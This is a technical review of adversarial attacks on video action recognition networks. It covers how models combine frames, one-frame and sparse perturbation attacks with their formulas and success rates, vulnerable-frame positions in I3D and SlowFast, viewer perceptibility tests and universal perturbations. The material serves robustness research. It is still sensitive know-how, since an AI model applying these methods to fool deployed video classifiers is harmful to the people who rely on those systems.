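# Robustness of video action recognition to perturbed frames, and the role of spatial and temporal attention

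## How video classifiers combine frames and how attacks on them are measured

Action recognition is the task of labelling the action in a video, such as high jump, knitting or playing the flute. The neural networks that do this take in a fixed number of frames, called a clip, and score every label on a fixed list. The label with the highest score is the answer. Researchers have known since 2013 that a small, deliberately computed change to the pixels of a still image can make a neural network misclassify it, even when a person sees no difference. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and video classifiers are vulnerable to it too.

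An attacker can also choose which frames of a video to alter. Suppose a model receives 32 consecutive frames, a little over a second of video, and the attacker changes one of them. *Just One Moment* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives the time that this frame spends on screen as 33 milliseconds at 30 frames per second and 40 milliseconds at 25. Whether the label changes depends largely on the model's temporal aggregation, the operation by which it combines evidence from different frames. Some models hold something like a vote, in which the 31 unaltered frames might be expected to outvote the altered one. Others mix the frames long before they compute any label.

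### Which frames reach the model

A ten-second video has around 300 frames, and video classifiers typically take 8, 16 or 32 at a time, chosen by a rule called frame sampling. In *Temporal Segment Networks for Action Recognition in Videos*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2017) cut the video into equal segments and draw one short snippet from each, reasoning that neighbouring frames are nearly identical and that a sparse sample of the whole video is more useful than a dense sample of one part. TimeSformer, which Bertasius, Wang and Torresani (2021) introduced in *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?*, takes 8 frames spaced 32 apart, so its clip spans roughly eight seconds.

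Altering a frame has no effect if the sampling rule skips it. A sampled frame makes up an eighth of TimeSformer's clip but only a thirty-second of a 32-frame clip. Many systems also classify several clips per video and average the results. *Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition and Description* (Donahue, Hendricks and colleagues, 2014) uses 16-frame clips that start every 8 frames, so a 100-frame video yields 11 clips, and each frame belongs to at most two of them. An attack that changes a clip's label may therefore not change the video's label. Attack experiments commonly fix the clip, alter it, and record whether that clip's label changed, without testing the effect on the video's label.

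### Averages, recurrence and convolution

The simplest aggregation is an average. A temporal segment network (TSN) runs the same image network on each of K snippets and takes the mean of the K scores for each label. Changing one snippet's score therefore moves the final score by 1/K as much, or 1/25 with the 25 snippets that Wang and colleagues use at test time. This weakens an attack on one snippet, but the attack can still succeed because TSN averages raw scores, which have no upper limit, before converting them to probabilities. Wang and colleagues also tried taking the maximum, where a small change to the highest score carries over in full and small changes to the others have no effect. They tried a weighted average too, in which the network computes each snippet's weight from its content, so altering a snippet can change its weight as well as its score.

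Recurrent models process the frames in order and carry a summary forward. In the network of Donahue and colleagues, known as LRCN, a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small learned filters across an image, turns frame t into a list of features xₜ. A recurrent layer then updates a hidden state h. In its basic form the update is

hₜ = g(Wₓxₜ + Wₕhₜ₋₁ + b),

where the W's are learned matrices, b is a learned offset and g squashes the result into a fixed range. LRCN uses a refinement, long short-term memory (LSTM), which adds a memory cell and learned gates that control how much of the old content the cell keeps. Since each state depends on the one before, a change in frame 1 enters every later state, whereas a change in the last frame enters only the last. LRCN predicts a label at every frame and averages the probabilities over the clip, so the prediction at the altered frame can never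 count for more than a sixteenth of the total. Anything beyond that has to come through the hidden state.

A 3D convolution slides its filters through time as well as across each frame. Its kernel size in time is the number of consecutive frames the filter covers, and its stride in time is the number of frames the filter moves at each step. In *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, Carreira and Zisserman (2017) built the best-known model of this type, I3D, by inflating the two-dimensional filters of an image classifier into three dimensions. In the version of I3D that Hwang and colleagues attacked, the first layer has a kernel of 5 frames and a stride of 2, and the pooling layer after it also has a stride of 2. Together they reduce 32 frames to 8 time steps near the start of the network.

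SlowFast, from *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (2018), runs two convolutional networks in parallel. The slow pathway takes one frame in every τ (typically 16), and the fast pathway samples several times more densely. Some frames pass through both pathways and the rest through the fast one alone. Designs like this treat frames unequally according to position, which can produce vulnerable frames, positions where a perturbation succeeds much more often than elsewhere.

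### Self-attention over space and time

Most recent video models rely on self-attention, which relates any part of a clip directly to any other. The model first cuts each frame into patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector called a token. A frame of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 of them, by the count in *Rethinking Video ViTs* (2022). Three learned matrices then produce a query, a key and a value from every token. In the standard definition, which Courant, Edberg and colleagues (2023) set out in *Transformers and visual Transformers*, the weight that token i gives to token j is

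wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d),

with q for queries, k for keys and d for the length of the key vectors. This function, the softmax, makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. The output for token i is the average of all the values under these weights. In a TSN every snippet has the fixed weight 1/K. Here the weights depend on content, and a change to one frame alters its keys and its values together, hence both how much the other tokens take from that frame and what they take.

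Models differ in which tokens they compare. Spatial attention compares patches within a frame. Temporal attention compares frames, or patches at the same place in different frames. Joint attention compares every patch of every frame with every other, while divided attention makes the temporal and spatial comparisons in separate steps. With s patches per frame and t frames, there are st tokens, so joint attention makes O(s²t²) comparisons. Divided attention makes s² comparisons in each of t frames and t² at each of s places, or O(s²t + st²) in total. For TimeSformer's 8 frames of 196 patches, joint attention makes about 2.5 million comparisons and divided attention 0.32 million. At 32 frames, the figures are 39 million and 1.4 million, and Bertasius and colleagues found that joint attention exhausted their GPU's memory. Divided attention was also slightly more accurate in their tests, though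 it has more parameters (121 million against 86 million).

Frames still affect one another when attention is split into a temporal step and a spatial step to save computation. If an attacker changes one patch in frame 5, temporal attention passes the change to the patch at the same place in every other frame, and spatial attention then spreads it to all the patches in those frames. After a single block, every token in the clip depends on the altered patch, and the attention weights determine how strongly.

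Attention models differ in how early they mix information across frames. *ViViT* (Arnab, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) describes a factorised encoder that processes each time step separately, reduces it to one vector, and then applies temporal attention to the vectors, much like an image network with an aggregation step on top. The paper also describes tokens that each cover a tubelet, a small block of video, instead of a patch from one frame. Tubelets combine neighbouring frames before the model applies attention, so the number of time steps inside the model need not equal the number of frames, as *Reweighting Framewise Attention in Video Transformers for Facial Expression Understanding* (2026) points out. If tubelets are two frames deep, changing one frame changes half the input pixels of every token at that time step. Video Swin, another widely used model, computes attention only within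 small three-dimensional windows and shifts the windows between layers, so a local change takes several layers to spread across the clip.

### What the attacker knows and does

Attacks are usually limited by a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change an attack may make to any pixel value. Hwang and colleagues use budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers 30 video classifiers from TSN to recent attention models, uses 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is equivalent to a budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale.

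In a white-box attack the attacker has the model itself and can compute the gradient of its loss, that is, how its error on the true label would respond to a small change in each pixel. The workhorse is I-FGSM, the iterative fast gradient sign method. To attack one frame x of a clip X with true label y, it repeats the following two lines N times, starting from the original frame x₀:

x′ = clip(xₙ + (ε/N) · sign(∇J(Xₙ, y)), 0, 255)

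xₙ₊₁ = x₀ + clip(x′ − x₀, −ε, ε)

J is the loss, and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the pixels of the chosen frame. The method uses only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 8 and the 30 iterations that Hwang and colleagues report, each step is about a quarter of one grey level. The outer clip operations keep pixel values in the valid range and the total change to each pixel within ε. To attack several or all frames, the attacker applies the same update to the pixels of each one.

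A black-box attacker cannot compute the victim model's gradients. The attacker can either compute the perturbation on a different model and hope that it transfers to the victim, or query the victim many times. *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2019) assumes an attacker who sees only the top label and its probability, and who estimates gradients by trying small random changes. An existing image attack, which the paper extended to video, needed a median of about 18,000 queries per video against C3D, an early 3D convolutional network.

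That figure is for an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label chosen in advance, and for this the same method needed about 208,000 queries and more than twice the average change per pixel. In a white-box setting, the attacker only has to lower the loss for the chosen label instead of raising it for the true one. The targeted attack is still harder, so its success rates are not comparable with those of untargeted attacks.

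### The videos

Papers on this topic often use four datasets. UCF101 has 13,320 videos in 101 classes, including sports, body movements and playing instruments. HMDB51 has about 7,000 clips of human motion in 51 classes. Kinetics-400 has 400 classes, each with more than 400 clips from YouTube. Something-Something v2 shows people doing simple things with everyday objects, such as pushing something to the left or right.

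Something-Something v2 depends more on the order of events than Kinetics-400 or UCF101 does. Bertasius and colleagues trained a version of TimeSformer with spatial attention only, so its attention layers could not relate one frame to another. It scored 76.9% on Kinetics-400, close to the 78.0% of divided attention, but 36.6% on Something-Something v2, where divided attention scored 59.5%. The larger gap shows that Something-Something v2 requires relating frames, and order is only one part of that. On UCF101, Donahue and colleagues got 67.4% from a network that classified single colour frames and averaged the results, and 68.2% after adding the LSTM. One clean frame is therefore often enough to label a Kinetics-400 or UCF101 clip correctly, and each clip contains many such frames. This redundancy offers little protection if one perturbed frame can still change the label.

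### Success rates and sizes

The attack success rate, which some papers call the fooling rate, is the share of correctly classified videos whose label the attack changes. In *VCR-Bench*, TimeSformer labels 75.18% of clean videos correctly and the attacks succeed, on average, on 66.06% of those, which leaves 25.52% of all videos still correct under attack. *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos* (2023) instead divides by all tested videos. The choice of denominator matters when a model has low accuracy on clean videos. For example, the LRCN that Wei, Chen and colleagues attacked classified only 37% of clean HMDB51 videos correctly.

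Papers usually measure the size of an attack by mean absolute perturbation, the average change per pixel. Definitions of this measure differ more seriously, because an average over the whole clip includes the frames the attacker left unchanged. Some papers also exclude failed attacks from the average, which can make a method's perturbations look smaller than they are.

These details matter most when a perturbation is temporally sparse, meaning that it alters few frames. *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos* (Wei, Zhu and Su, 2018) does not fix the perturbation's size in advance. Its attack searches for a perturbation that fools the model, with a penalty on size. On 40-frame videos, the mean absolute perturbation was 0.07 when all 40 frames were altered, 0.61 with 8 frames, 1.05 with 4 and 1.93 with one. The 1.93 is probably an average over the altered frame alone. If it were an average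 over all 40 frames, the altered frame would have changed by about 77 grey levels per pixel, which would be plainly visible, and the paper presents the altered frames as indistinguishable from the originals. On that reading, the one-frame attack changed its frame nearly thirty times as much as the 40-frame attack changed a typical frame.

Wei, Chen and colleagues report both kinds of average. In a test on 30 UCF101 videos, they varied how strongly their method favored altering fewer frames. When the number of altered frames fell from about 13 out of 16 to 2.6, the whole-clip average barely changed, from 3.7 to 3.6, but the average over altered pixels more than doubled, from 3.8 to 8.0. Even 8.0 may understate the change to those pixels. If every video were alike, a whole-clip average of 3.6 would mean an average of about 22 over the 2.6 altered frames, so either the videos differed widely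 or the two averages do not cover quite the same thing.

Attacks that alter fewer frames usually change each one more, so the number of frames alone does not show how small an attack is. *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers* (2018), which covers models that take in the apparent motion between frames, found that this pattern did not always hold. As ε (the maximum change per pixel) rose, one version of the attack needed fewer frames, but another mostly needed more. Attacks are easiest to compare when they use the same ε. An attacker limited to one frame at ε = 8 has strictly fewer options than one who may alter every frame at ε = 8, and a high success rate with one frame cannot come from a larger change per pixel.

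## Perturbing a few frames of a recurrent model

In *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, Wei and colleagues designed an attack on networks with a recurrent layer. They expected that an attacker could alter a few frames and the network would carry the error into the rest. The networks they attacked resemble LRCN and, like it, choose a label by averaging the outputs at all frames. In their 2018 preprint, Wei and colleagues described the work as the first on adversarial videos. They narrowed this to the first white-box attack in the version published at the AI conference AAAI in 2019, because others had already fooled Google's video-labelling service in 2017.

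### A penalty that empties whole frames

The attack searches for a perturbation E, with one part Eₜ for each of the T frames, that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

λ(‖E₁‖₂ + ‖E₂‖₂ + … + ‖E_T‖₂) − log(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the true label of the altered video, and ‖Eₜ‖₂ is the l2 norm of frame t's perturbation, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The sum of these norms over the frames is the l2,1 norm of E, and λ sets its weight. The second term falls to zero as p does, so once p is close to zero, the objective can be reduced further mainly by shrinking the perturbation.

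Suppose an attacker can either change one frame by 4 units or change four frames by 2 units each. The ordinary l2 norm over the whole video is 4 in both cases, since √(2² + 2² + 2² + 2²) = 4. The l2,1 norm is 4 in the first case and 8 in the second, so penalising it favours concentrating the change in one frame. Each unit of change in a frame adds λ to the penalty, including the first change to a clean frame, so altering a frame lowers the objective only if the second term falls by more than the penalty rises. With the ordinary l2 norm, a slight change to a clean frame adds almost nothing to the penalty once other frames have been changed, so most frames are altered. Within a single frame, the l2,1 norm is just an l2 norm, so it does not encourage changes confined to a few pixels.

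The l2,1 norm has no gradient at zero, so Wei and colleagues start every pixel's change at 0.0001 and then optimise it with Adam. The penalty leaves some frames with almost no perturbation.

The penalty does not let the attacker choose how many frames to alter, so Wei and colleagues add a temporal mask M, which is 1 for frames that may change and 0 for the others. They replace E with M·E throughout. In their main experiment, only the first 8, 4 or 1 of a video's 40 frames may change.

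### How the error reaches clean frames

An altered frame makes the recurrent layer's hidden state wrong. The layer then combines that state with the correct features of the next frame, which is unaltered. Wei and colleagues call this propagation.

How far the error travels depends on how much of it survives each step. In the plain recurrent update of the previous section, a small error dₜ₋₁ in the state becomes approximately

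dₜ ≈ GₜWₕdₜ₋₁

at the next clean frame, where Gₜ contains the slopes of the squashing function g. If each step shrank the error by 10%, less than 2% of it would remain after 39 clean frames. At 2% per step, about 45% would remain. An LSTM's memory cell can keep its content nearly unchanged for many steps, which helps it remember the start of an action and would also preserve an error planted there.

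Wei and colleagues' examples fit this account. In one, the attacked network labelled a video of a baby crawling as basketball. The perturbation shrank along the video and almost vanished in the last 20 frames, but the network still gave those frames the wrong label. Perturbations also declined over time under the ordinary l2 norm, which does not push the attack towards using few frames. A perturbation of a given size has more effect early on because it carries into more of the later states.

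Wei and colleagues then used the mask to keep the last 32 frames of four videos clean. The network still mislabelled all of these frames except the last four in one video. That video's overall label, which depends on all 40 frames, stayed wrong. The effect of the perturbation on later frames evidently fades, but four examples are too few to tell how quickly it usually does. The AAAI version adds four successful attacks on randomly placed frames, so the altered frames do not have to come first, but it gives no success rate for random placement.

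### Success with eight, four and one frames

The table gives the results on the UCF101 test set. The last column is calculated on the assumption, discussed below, that the published averages cover only the altered frames.

| Frames altered, of 40 | Attack success | Mean absolute perturbation | Same change averaged over all 40 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 | 0.12 |
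| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 | 0.05 |

Altering a tenth of the frames was nearly as effective as altering all of them. The attack still succeeded on most videos when only one frame was altered. This is hard to explain unless the change also affects the model's outputs for other frames, because the altered frame's own output makes up only a fortieth of the average.

Wei and colleagues divide by "the number of pixels" without saying which pixels, and the AAAI version keeps the same definition and the same figures in the table. The previous section gave the reason to think that the 1.93 covers only the altered frame. Later papers that compare against this attack take the average over the whole video, including *Sparse Adversarial Attack for Video via Gradient-Based Keyframe Selection* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) and *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks via Superpixel-Based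 Jacobian Computation* (2022).

The one-frame attack made the largest change of the four per altered frame, but the smallest when averaged over the whole video. This may be partly because the one-frame average covers only the successful attacks, which were probably on easier videos.

The attack has no fixed ε, so 59.7% is the success rate of one search with a particular λ and running time, not a limit on what changing one frame can do. Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*, re-ran the attack on their own CNN with an LSTM, using 200 UCF101 test videos of 40 frames and at most 100 iterations. They got 52.8% with one frame and 91.3% with four, close to the original results. On HMDB51, however, altering only the first frame fooled the same type of model on 95.2% of videos. The one-frame success rate can nearly double with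 the dataset and the model trained on it, so a single figure for recurrent models in general would mean little.

Altering fewer frames also saves computation. One iteration took Wei and colleagues 2.85 seconds with all 40 frames and 0.09 seconds with one. Propagation makes this saving possible because it lets them cut the video down to its first few frames, compute a perturbation for that short video, and put the altered frames back into the full one.

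### Does a longer memory make a model easier to fool?

Wei and colleagues used this shortcut to compare four ways of combining frames: a plain recurrent network (RNN), an LSTM, a gated recurrent unit (GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM), and average pooling with no recurrent layer. They computed each perturbation on the first 20 frames and left the other 20 clean. They used the ordinary l2 penalty because the l2,1 penalty would have left many of the first 20 frames unperturbed, so less error would have carried forward.

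The attack succeeded on 100% of videos for the LSTM and the GRU, 95.2% for the plain RNN and 87.3% for pooling. Success rates differed more when perturbations computed on one network were tested on another. Perturbations computed on the pooling network fooled the LSTM on 96.8% of videos and the GRU on 95.2%, more often than they fooled the pooling network itself. Perturbations computed on the recurrent networks fooled the pooling network on only 67% to 77% of videos. Wei and colleagues conclude that long memory helps perturbations propagate, which makes LSTMs and GRUs easier to attack than plain RNNs.

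The contrast with pooling is fairly convincing, since the same altered frames did more damage when a recurrent layer followed. The ranking among recurrent networks is less certain. When Mu and colleagues altered seven frames with the same method, perturbations computed on an LSTM or a GRU fooled a plain RNN every time, while those computed on the plain RNN fooled the LSTM on 34% of videos and the GRU on 41%. (The paper is inconsistent about which network is the source and which is the target, but its discussion of the results fits only this reading.) Mu and colleagues attribute the plain RNN's weakness to its low accuracy, which reached 65% in training, compared with 73% for the GRU. If a model only barely classifies a video correctly, a small perturbation is enough to change the result, and this may matter more than the length of the model's memory.

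### One frame in two flow fields

A change to one frame can also spread without a hidden state. Many action recognition systems of the 2010s used optical flow, an estimate of how far each point moves between one frame and the next. *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*, by Inkawhich and colleagues, attacks a model that takes 11 frames, computes the 10 flow fields between neighbours, and feeds all 10 at once to an image network. If Fₙ is the flow from frame xₙ to frame xₙ₊₁, the gradient of the loss J for any frame except the first and last has two parts:

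∂J/∂xₙ = (∂J/∂Fₙ₋₁)(∂Fₙ₋₁/∂xₙ) + (∂J/∂Fₙ)(∂Fₙ/∂xₙ)

The first part comes from the flow that ends at the frame, and the second from the flow that starts there. Altering one interior frame therefore changes two of the ten flow fields that the classifier receives.

These gradients are hard to compute with standard flow algorithms, so Inkawhich and colleagues estimated flow with a neural network, FlowNet2. Their iterative attack ranks the frames by the average size of the gradient and alters the top one by a single step of size ε. If the predicted label doesn't change, the attack moves on to another frame, and it never alters the same frame twice. One version computes the gradients once at the start, and the other recomputes them after every unsuccessful step.

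Both versions needed between two and three altered frames on average when they succeeded. At the smallest ε tested, 0.005 (about 1.3 grey levels, if ε is a fraction of the pixel range), the version that recomputes gradients cut accuracy on UCF101 from 74.0% to 3.8%. Altering all 11 frames in a single step left it at 25.7%. The sparse version that computed gradients only once left accuracy at 25.3%, so the advantage came from recomputing gradients rather than from altering fewer frames.

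Perturbing a single frame was often enough to change the label, which the averages don't show. Over all values of ε, nearly 60% of successful attacks needed only one frame in the version with fixed gradients, and over 40% did in the other. The two versions treat the first frame identically, so these shares differ only because the versions add different numbers of successes later. Allowing for that, a single gradient step on one frame changed the label of roughly 40% to 45% of the correctly classified 11-frame clips.

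Inkawhich and colleagues also tested whole-video classification, averaging the predictions for all non-overlapping clips to label each video. They attacked the clips in order until the video's label changed. At ε = 0.005, accuracy fell from 81.0% to 3.9%, much as it did for single clips. Averaging gave little protection against an attacker who could perturb every clip, though the paper does not report how many frames per video the attack had to perturb.

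Much of the effect depended on the flow network. When a model used TV-L1, a conventional flow algorithm, perturbations computed through FlowNet2 with the same ε lowered its accuracy only from 69.6% to 62.5%. At ε = 0.035, they lowered it to 23.8%.

### Models without a hidden state

These experiments do not show how vulnerable other kinds of model are to a change in one frame. The only model without recurrence that Wei and colleagues attacked was the pooling network, and they altered half its frames. They report no one-frame result for it, though that comparison would best isolate the effect of the hidden state. Mu and colleagues allow a rougher comparison. When they re-ran the attack, again perturbing only the first frame, it fooled an image network with no recurrent layer on 42% of UCF101 videos, against 53% for the CNN with an LSTM. The models differ in other ways too, but a gap of 11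 points suggests that one frame can decide a label without propagation.

The method was less effective on 3D convolutional networks. Xu and colleagues needed an average of 144 iterations to fool C3D, compared with 51 for LRCN with the same share of frames altered. Hwang and colleagues, who got success rates of 68% to 81% on three newer networks, attribute the weaker performance to the method's reliance on propagation through an LSTM. The first frame is a good choice in a recurrent model but not necessarily in a convolutional one, so these results are not evidence that convolutional models are more robust. Mu and colleagues fooled I3D on only 10% of UCF101 videos when they used the older method on the first frame, but on 99.9% with their own attack, which searches for the best frame and slightly warps the image as well as adding noise. Their attack had a success rate of only 57.2% on the CNN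 with an LSTM, and they judged this recurrent model the most robust of the three they tested.

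## Perturbing one frame of a convolutional model

In *Just One Moment*, Hwang and colleagues attacked each frame position in a clip, one at a time, to find the most effective one. They drew ten videos from each class of Kinetics-400, 4,000 in total, and attacked three convolutional networks from MMAction2, an open-source library of video models. The networks were I3D, SlowFast and the interaction-reduced channel-separated network (ir-CSN), which splits 3D convolutions into operations that need less computation. All three take 32 frames at a time.

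They ran I-FGSM on one frame at a time, at each position, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16. They also tried adding random noise between −64 and 64 to each pixel of one frame. This noise changes a pixel by about 32 grey levels on average, 16 times as much as the smallest I-FGSM budget allows, but it does not use the model's gradients.

### Vulnerable frames

In I3D and SlowFast, the attack succeeded far more often at every fourth frame (3, 7, ..., 31 in I3D and 1, 5, ..., 29 in SlowFast) than at the frames in between. These positions were the same at every budget. ir-CSN had no such cycle and was fairly vulnerable at every frame.

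Random noise changed the label of no more than about 12% of clips at any position. Even so, testing it on a random sample of 100 clips was enough to identify the most vulnerable frame of each model, which was the 31st in I3D, the 29th in SlowFast and the first in ir-CSN. An attacker can therefore find the best position without gradients by testing 32 positions on 100 clips and checking whether the label changes, which takes about 3,200 queries. Only computing the perturbation requires more access to the model than these queries.

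### Where I3D's cycle of four comes from

Hwang and colleagues trace the pattern in I3D to its first two layers. The first layer's kernel covers five frames and moves two frames at a time. Which frames it covers depends on the padding, the blank frames that a network adds at each end of a clip so that the kernel can reach the edges. The paper does not give the padding, but an older version of the library's code, MMAction2's *Source code for mmaction.models.backbones.resnet3d*, adds two frames of zeros at each end. On that assumption, output j of the layer, counting from 0, covers frames

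2j − 1, 2j, 2j + 1, 2j + 2 and 2j + 3.

Output 0 covers two blank frames and frames 1 to 3. Output 1 covers frames 1 to 5, and the last output, 15, covers frames 29 to 32 and one blank frame.

A pooling layer comes next. It takes the maximum over small areas of the image, but it handles one time step at a time and has a stride of 2. In time, then, it compares nothing. It keeps outputs 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 14, and discards the other eight. Setting j = 2m, the outputs that remain cover frames

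4m − 1, 4m, 4m + 1, 4m + 2 and 4m + 3, for m = 0, 1, …, 7.

A kernel that moved one frame at a time would have 32 windows. The two strides keep every fourth window, and the eight that remain end at frames 3, 7, 11, 15, 19, 23, 27 and 31, which are the vulnerable frames.

The end of the window matters because I3D's kernel does not weigh its five frames equally. Hwang and colleagues measured the average magnitude of its weights as 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, from the first frame to the fifth. The fifth frame has more weight than the other four together. Each window also starts on the frame where the one before it ended, so most of the vulnerable frames count twice. Adding up the weights gives each frame's total influence on what the rest of the network receives:

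| Frames | Place in the remaining windows | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, …, 27 | fifth in one, first in the next | 0.11 |
| 31 | fifth in the last window | 0.10 |
| 2, 6, …, 30 | fourth | 0.03 |
| 1, 5, …, 29 | third | 0.02 |
| 4, 8, …, 28 | second | 0.01 |
| 32 | none | 0 |

With equal weights, the strides would still produce a weaker version of the same cycle, because frames 3 to 27 of the cycle would appear in two windows and the rest in at most one. But frame 31 is the most vulnerable even though it appears in only one window, so the uneven weights seem to matter more than the overlap. Neither the weights nor the overlap explains why frame 31 is more vulnerable than frame 27. With this padding, no change to frame 32 can affect I3D's answer.

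The uneven weights probably came from training. When MMAction2 inflates an image filter to cover five frames, it divides the original weights equally among them. If the I3D that Hwang and colleagues downloaded was initialized this way, training moved most of the weight to the last frame, and they do not explain why.

The table may also help explain why Mu and colleagues rarely fooled I3D by perturbing the first frame but nearly always did when they searched for the best frame to perturb. In Hwang and colleagues' I3D, the first frame has one fifth the weight of frame 31. This is at most a partial explanation, because Mu and colleagues may have used a version with a different first layer, and their two attacks differed in other ways.

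A 3D convolutional network does not need any of this layout. In the current MMAction2 code, the first layer has a three-frame kernel by default and the first two layers have a temporal stride of 1, though users can still set the older values. With the new defaults, these layers do not downsample in time, so they no longer produce the cycle of four.

### SlowFast and ir-CSN

SlowFast's fast pathway processes all 32 frames, and its slow pathway processes every fourth frame, starting with the first. The eight vulnerable frames are the ones that enter both pathways. The fast pathway is built like I3D but has a temporal stride of 1, so it adds no cycle of vulnerability of its own.

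Hwang and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to both pathways using these frames, but their results would fit equally well if the slow pathway alone were responsible. Each vulnerable frame makes up an eighth of the slow pathway's input and a thirty-second of the fast pathway's. Every frame that enters the slow pathway also enters the fast one, so attacking single frames of an unmodified SlowFast cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

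In ir-CSN, the first convolution and the first pooling layer both have a stride of 1, and the model treats every frame in much the same way. At ε = 16, the attack succeeded on 75.4% of clips even at the least vulnerable position, and on 97% at the first frame. Success rose towards both ends of the clip, which Hwang and colleagues tentatively attribute to the zero padding, since a perturbation would stand out more next to blank frames.

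Hwang and colleagues conclude that efforts to model time efficiently cause the vulnerability. Their evidence is good on which frames are vulnerable, but weaker on why perturbing a single frame is enough. The arithmetic predicts eight vulnerable positions of 32 in I3D and a different eight in SlowFast, and both sets match the measurements. But ir-CSN lacks the early strides and an attacker can still fool it through any frame, so the strides are not necessary for the attack. They may make the most vulnerable frame easier to exploit, since ir-CSN's was harder to exploit than those of the other two models at every budget. However, ir-CSN also has 152 layers where the others have 50, and it uses a different kind of convolution, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the strides.

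A more direct test would be to add one blank frame to the start of the clip. I3D's vulnerable frames should then move from 3, 7, 11 and so on to 2, 6, 10 and so on, without any retraining. Hwang and colleagues do not report a test like this, or one that retrains the same network with different strides.

### Success at the most vulnerable frame

The main attack applies I-FGSM only to the frame where each model is most vulnerable. The last column gives the success rate of Wei and colleagues' sparse attack, which Hwang and colleagues ran on the same models.

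| Model | Frame | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | Earlier sparse attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 31 | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 81% |
| SlowFast | 29 | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% | 72% |
| ir-CSN | 1 | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% | 68% |

The attack at ε = 2 changed I3D's prediction on five clips in six, even though it altered only one of the 32 frames in each clip. Averaged over all 32 frames, the change to each pixel was at most 0.06 of a grey level.

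The one-frame attack did better than the sparse attack everywhere except on ir-CSN at ε = 2, though the two were almost level on I3D and SlowFast at that ε. The attacks were not compared at equal strength, since the sparse attack has no fixed ε, and Hwang and colleagues do not say how many frames it altered or by how much. Still, the comparison suggests that a simple attack at a well-chosen position can beat a more elaborate one designed around a recurrent layer.

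Wei and colleagues' one-frame attack fooled their LSTM, a recurrent model, on about 60% of videos, with changes probably about as large as ε = 2 permits. At ε = 2, the three convolutional models were fooled on 60% to 83% of clips. The comparison is rough because the datasets and attacks differ, but it gives no sign that lacking a hidden state protects a model from a change to one frame.

Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) repeated the one-frame attack in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, which tests a defence that shuffles the frames. They added a fourth convolutional network, X3D, which takes 16 frames, and used 1,900 Kinetics-400 videos that all four models classify correctly. The table shows the remaining accuracy without any defence, next to the result of running I-FGSM on every frame at ε = 4.

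| Model | One frame altered | All frames altered, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| I3D | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| SlowFast | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| ir-CSN | 9.9% | 8.3% |
| X3D | 1.7% | 1.8% |

Altering one frame did nearly as much damage as altering all of them. The paper does not state the budget of the one-frame attack, but its figures for the three older models are close to those in *Just One Moment* at ε = 8, where the attack failed on 1%, 4% and 9% of clips. If the one-frame attack also used ε = 8, doubling the change per pixel in one frame roughly made up for leaving the others unchanged.

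### What viewers notice

Hwang and colleagues also asked 15 people whether they could see the attack. Each participant watched an original video and its altered version for three seconds each, in random order with a grey image in between, and then said whether the two differed. The 48 altered videos came from four originals, four budgets and three models. Participants also compared pairs of identical videos, which gives a false-alarm rate. In a separate comparison, they viewed each altered frame and its original as still images for two seconds each.

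Participants easily spotted the altered frames as stills at the larger budgets. In two examples computed for I3D, the number who noticed the change, out of 15, was 2 in both at ε = 2, 6 and 8 at ε = 4, 13 in both at ε = 8, and 13 and 14 at ε = 16. When the same frames appeared inside a video, no more than 2 people noticed at any budget. Over the whole test, participants reported a difference less often in the altered videos than in pairs of identical ones. But they easily detected the flickering attack from *Over the Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks* (2021), which shifts the overall colour of every frame.

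At ε = 8 and above, then, viewers miss the attack because the perturbed frame is on screen for only a thirtieth of a second, not because the change is too small to see. Pausing the video on that frame would make the change easier to spot, and the short display time doesn't limit software that compares each frame with its neighbours. Four source videos are too few to tell whether viewers would notice the attack more often in some scenes, such as a plain wall or a dark room.

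### One perturbation for many videos

Computing a new perturbation for each clip takes time and requires the clip in advance. A universal perturbation avoids this, since the attacker computes it once and adds it to any video. Hwang and colleagues replaced the gradient in I-FGSM with an average over K training videos:

G = (1/K) Σₖ Σᵢ ∇J(Xₖ, yₖ)

Here Xₖ is the k-th video, yₖ is its true label, and i runs over a chosen set of target frames. The gradient is with respect to the pixels of frame i. Each step moves the perturbation in the direction of the sign of G. They used 100 steps and budgets of 32, 48 and 64, and tested the result on 1,000 videos that were not used to compute it.

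A perturbation at ε = 32, computed from 1,500 training videos and applied only to the most vulnerable frame, fooled each of the three models on more than 80% of the new videos. The random noise, with about the same average size, fooled them on at most 12%, so the effect depends on the perturbation's pattern and not only on its size.

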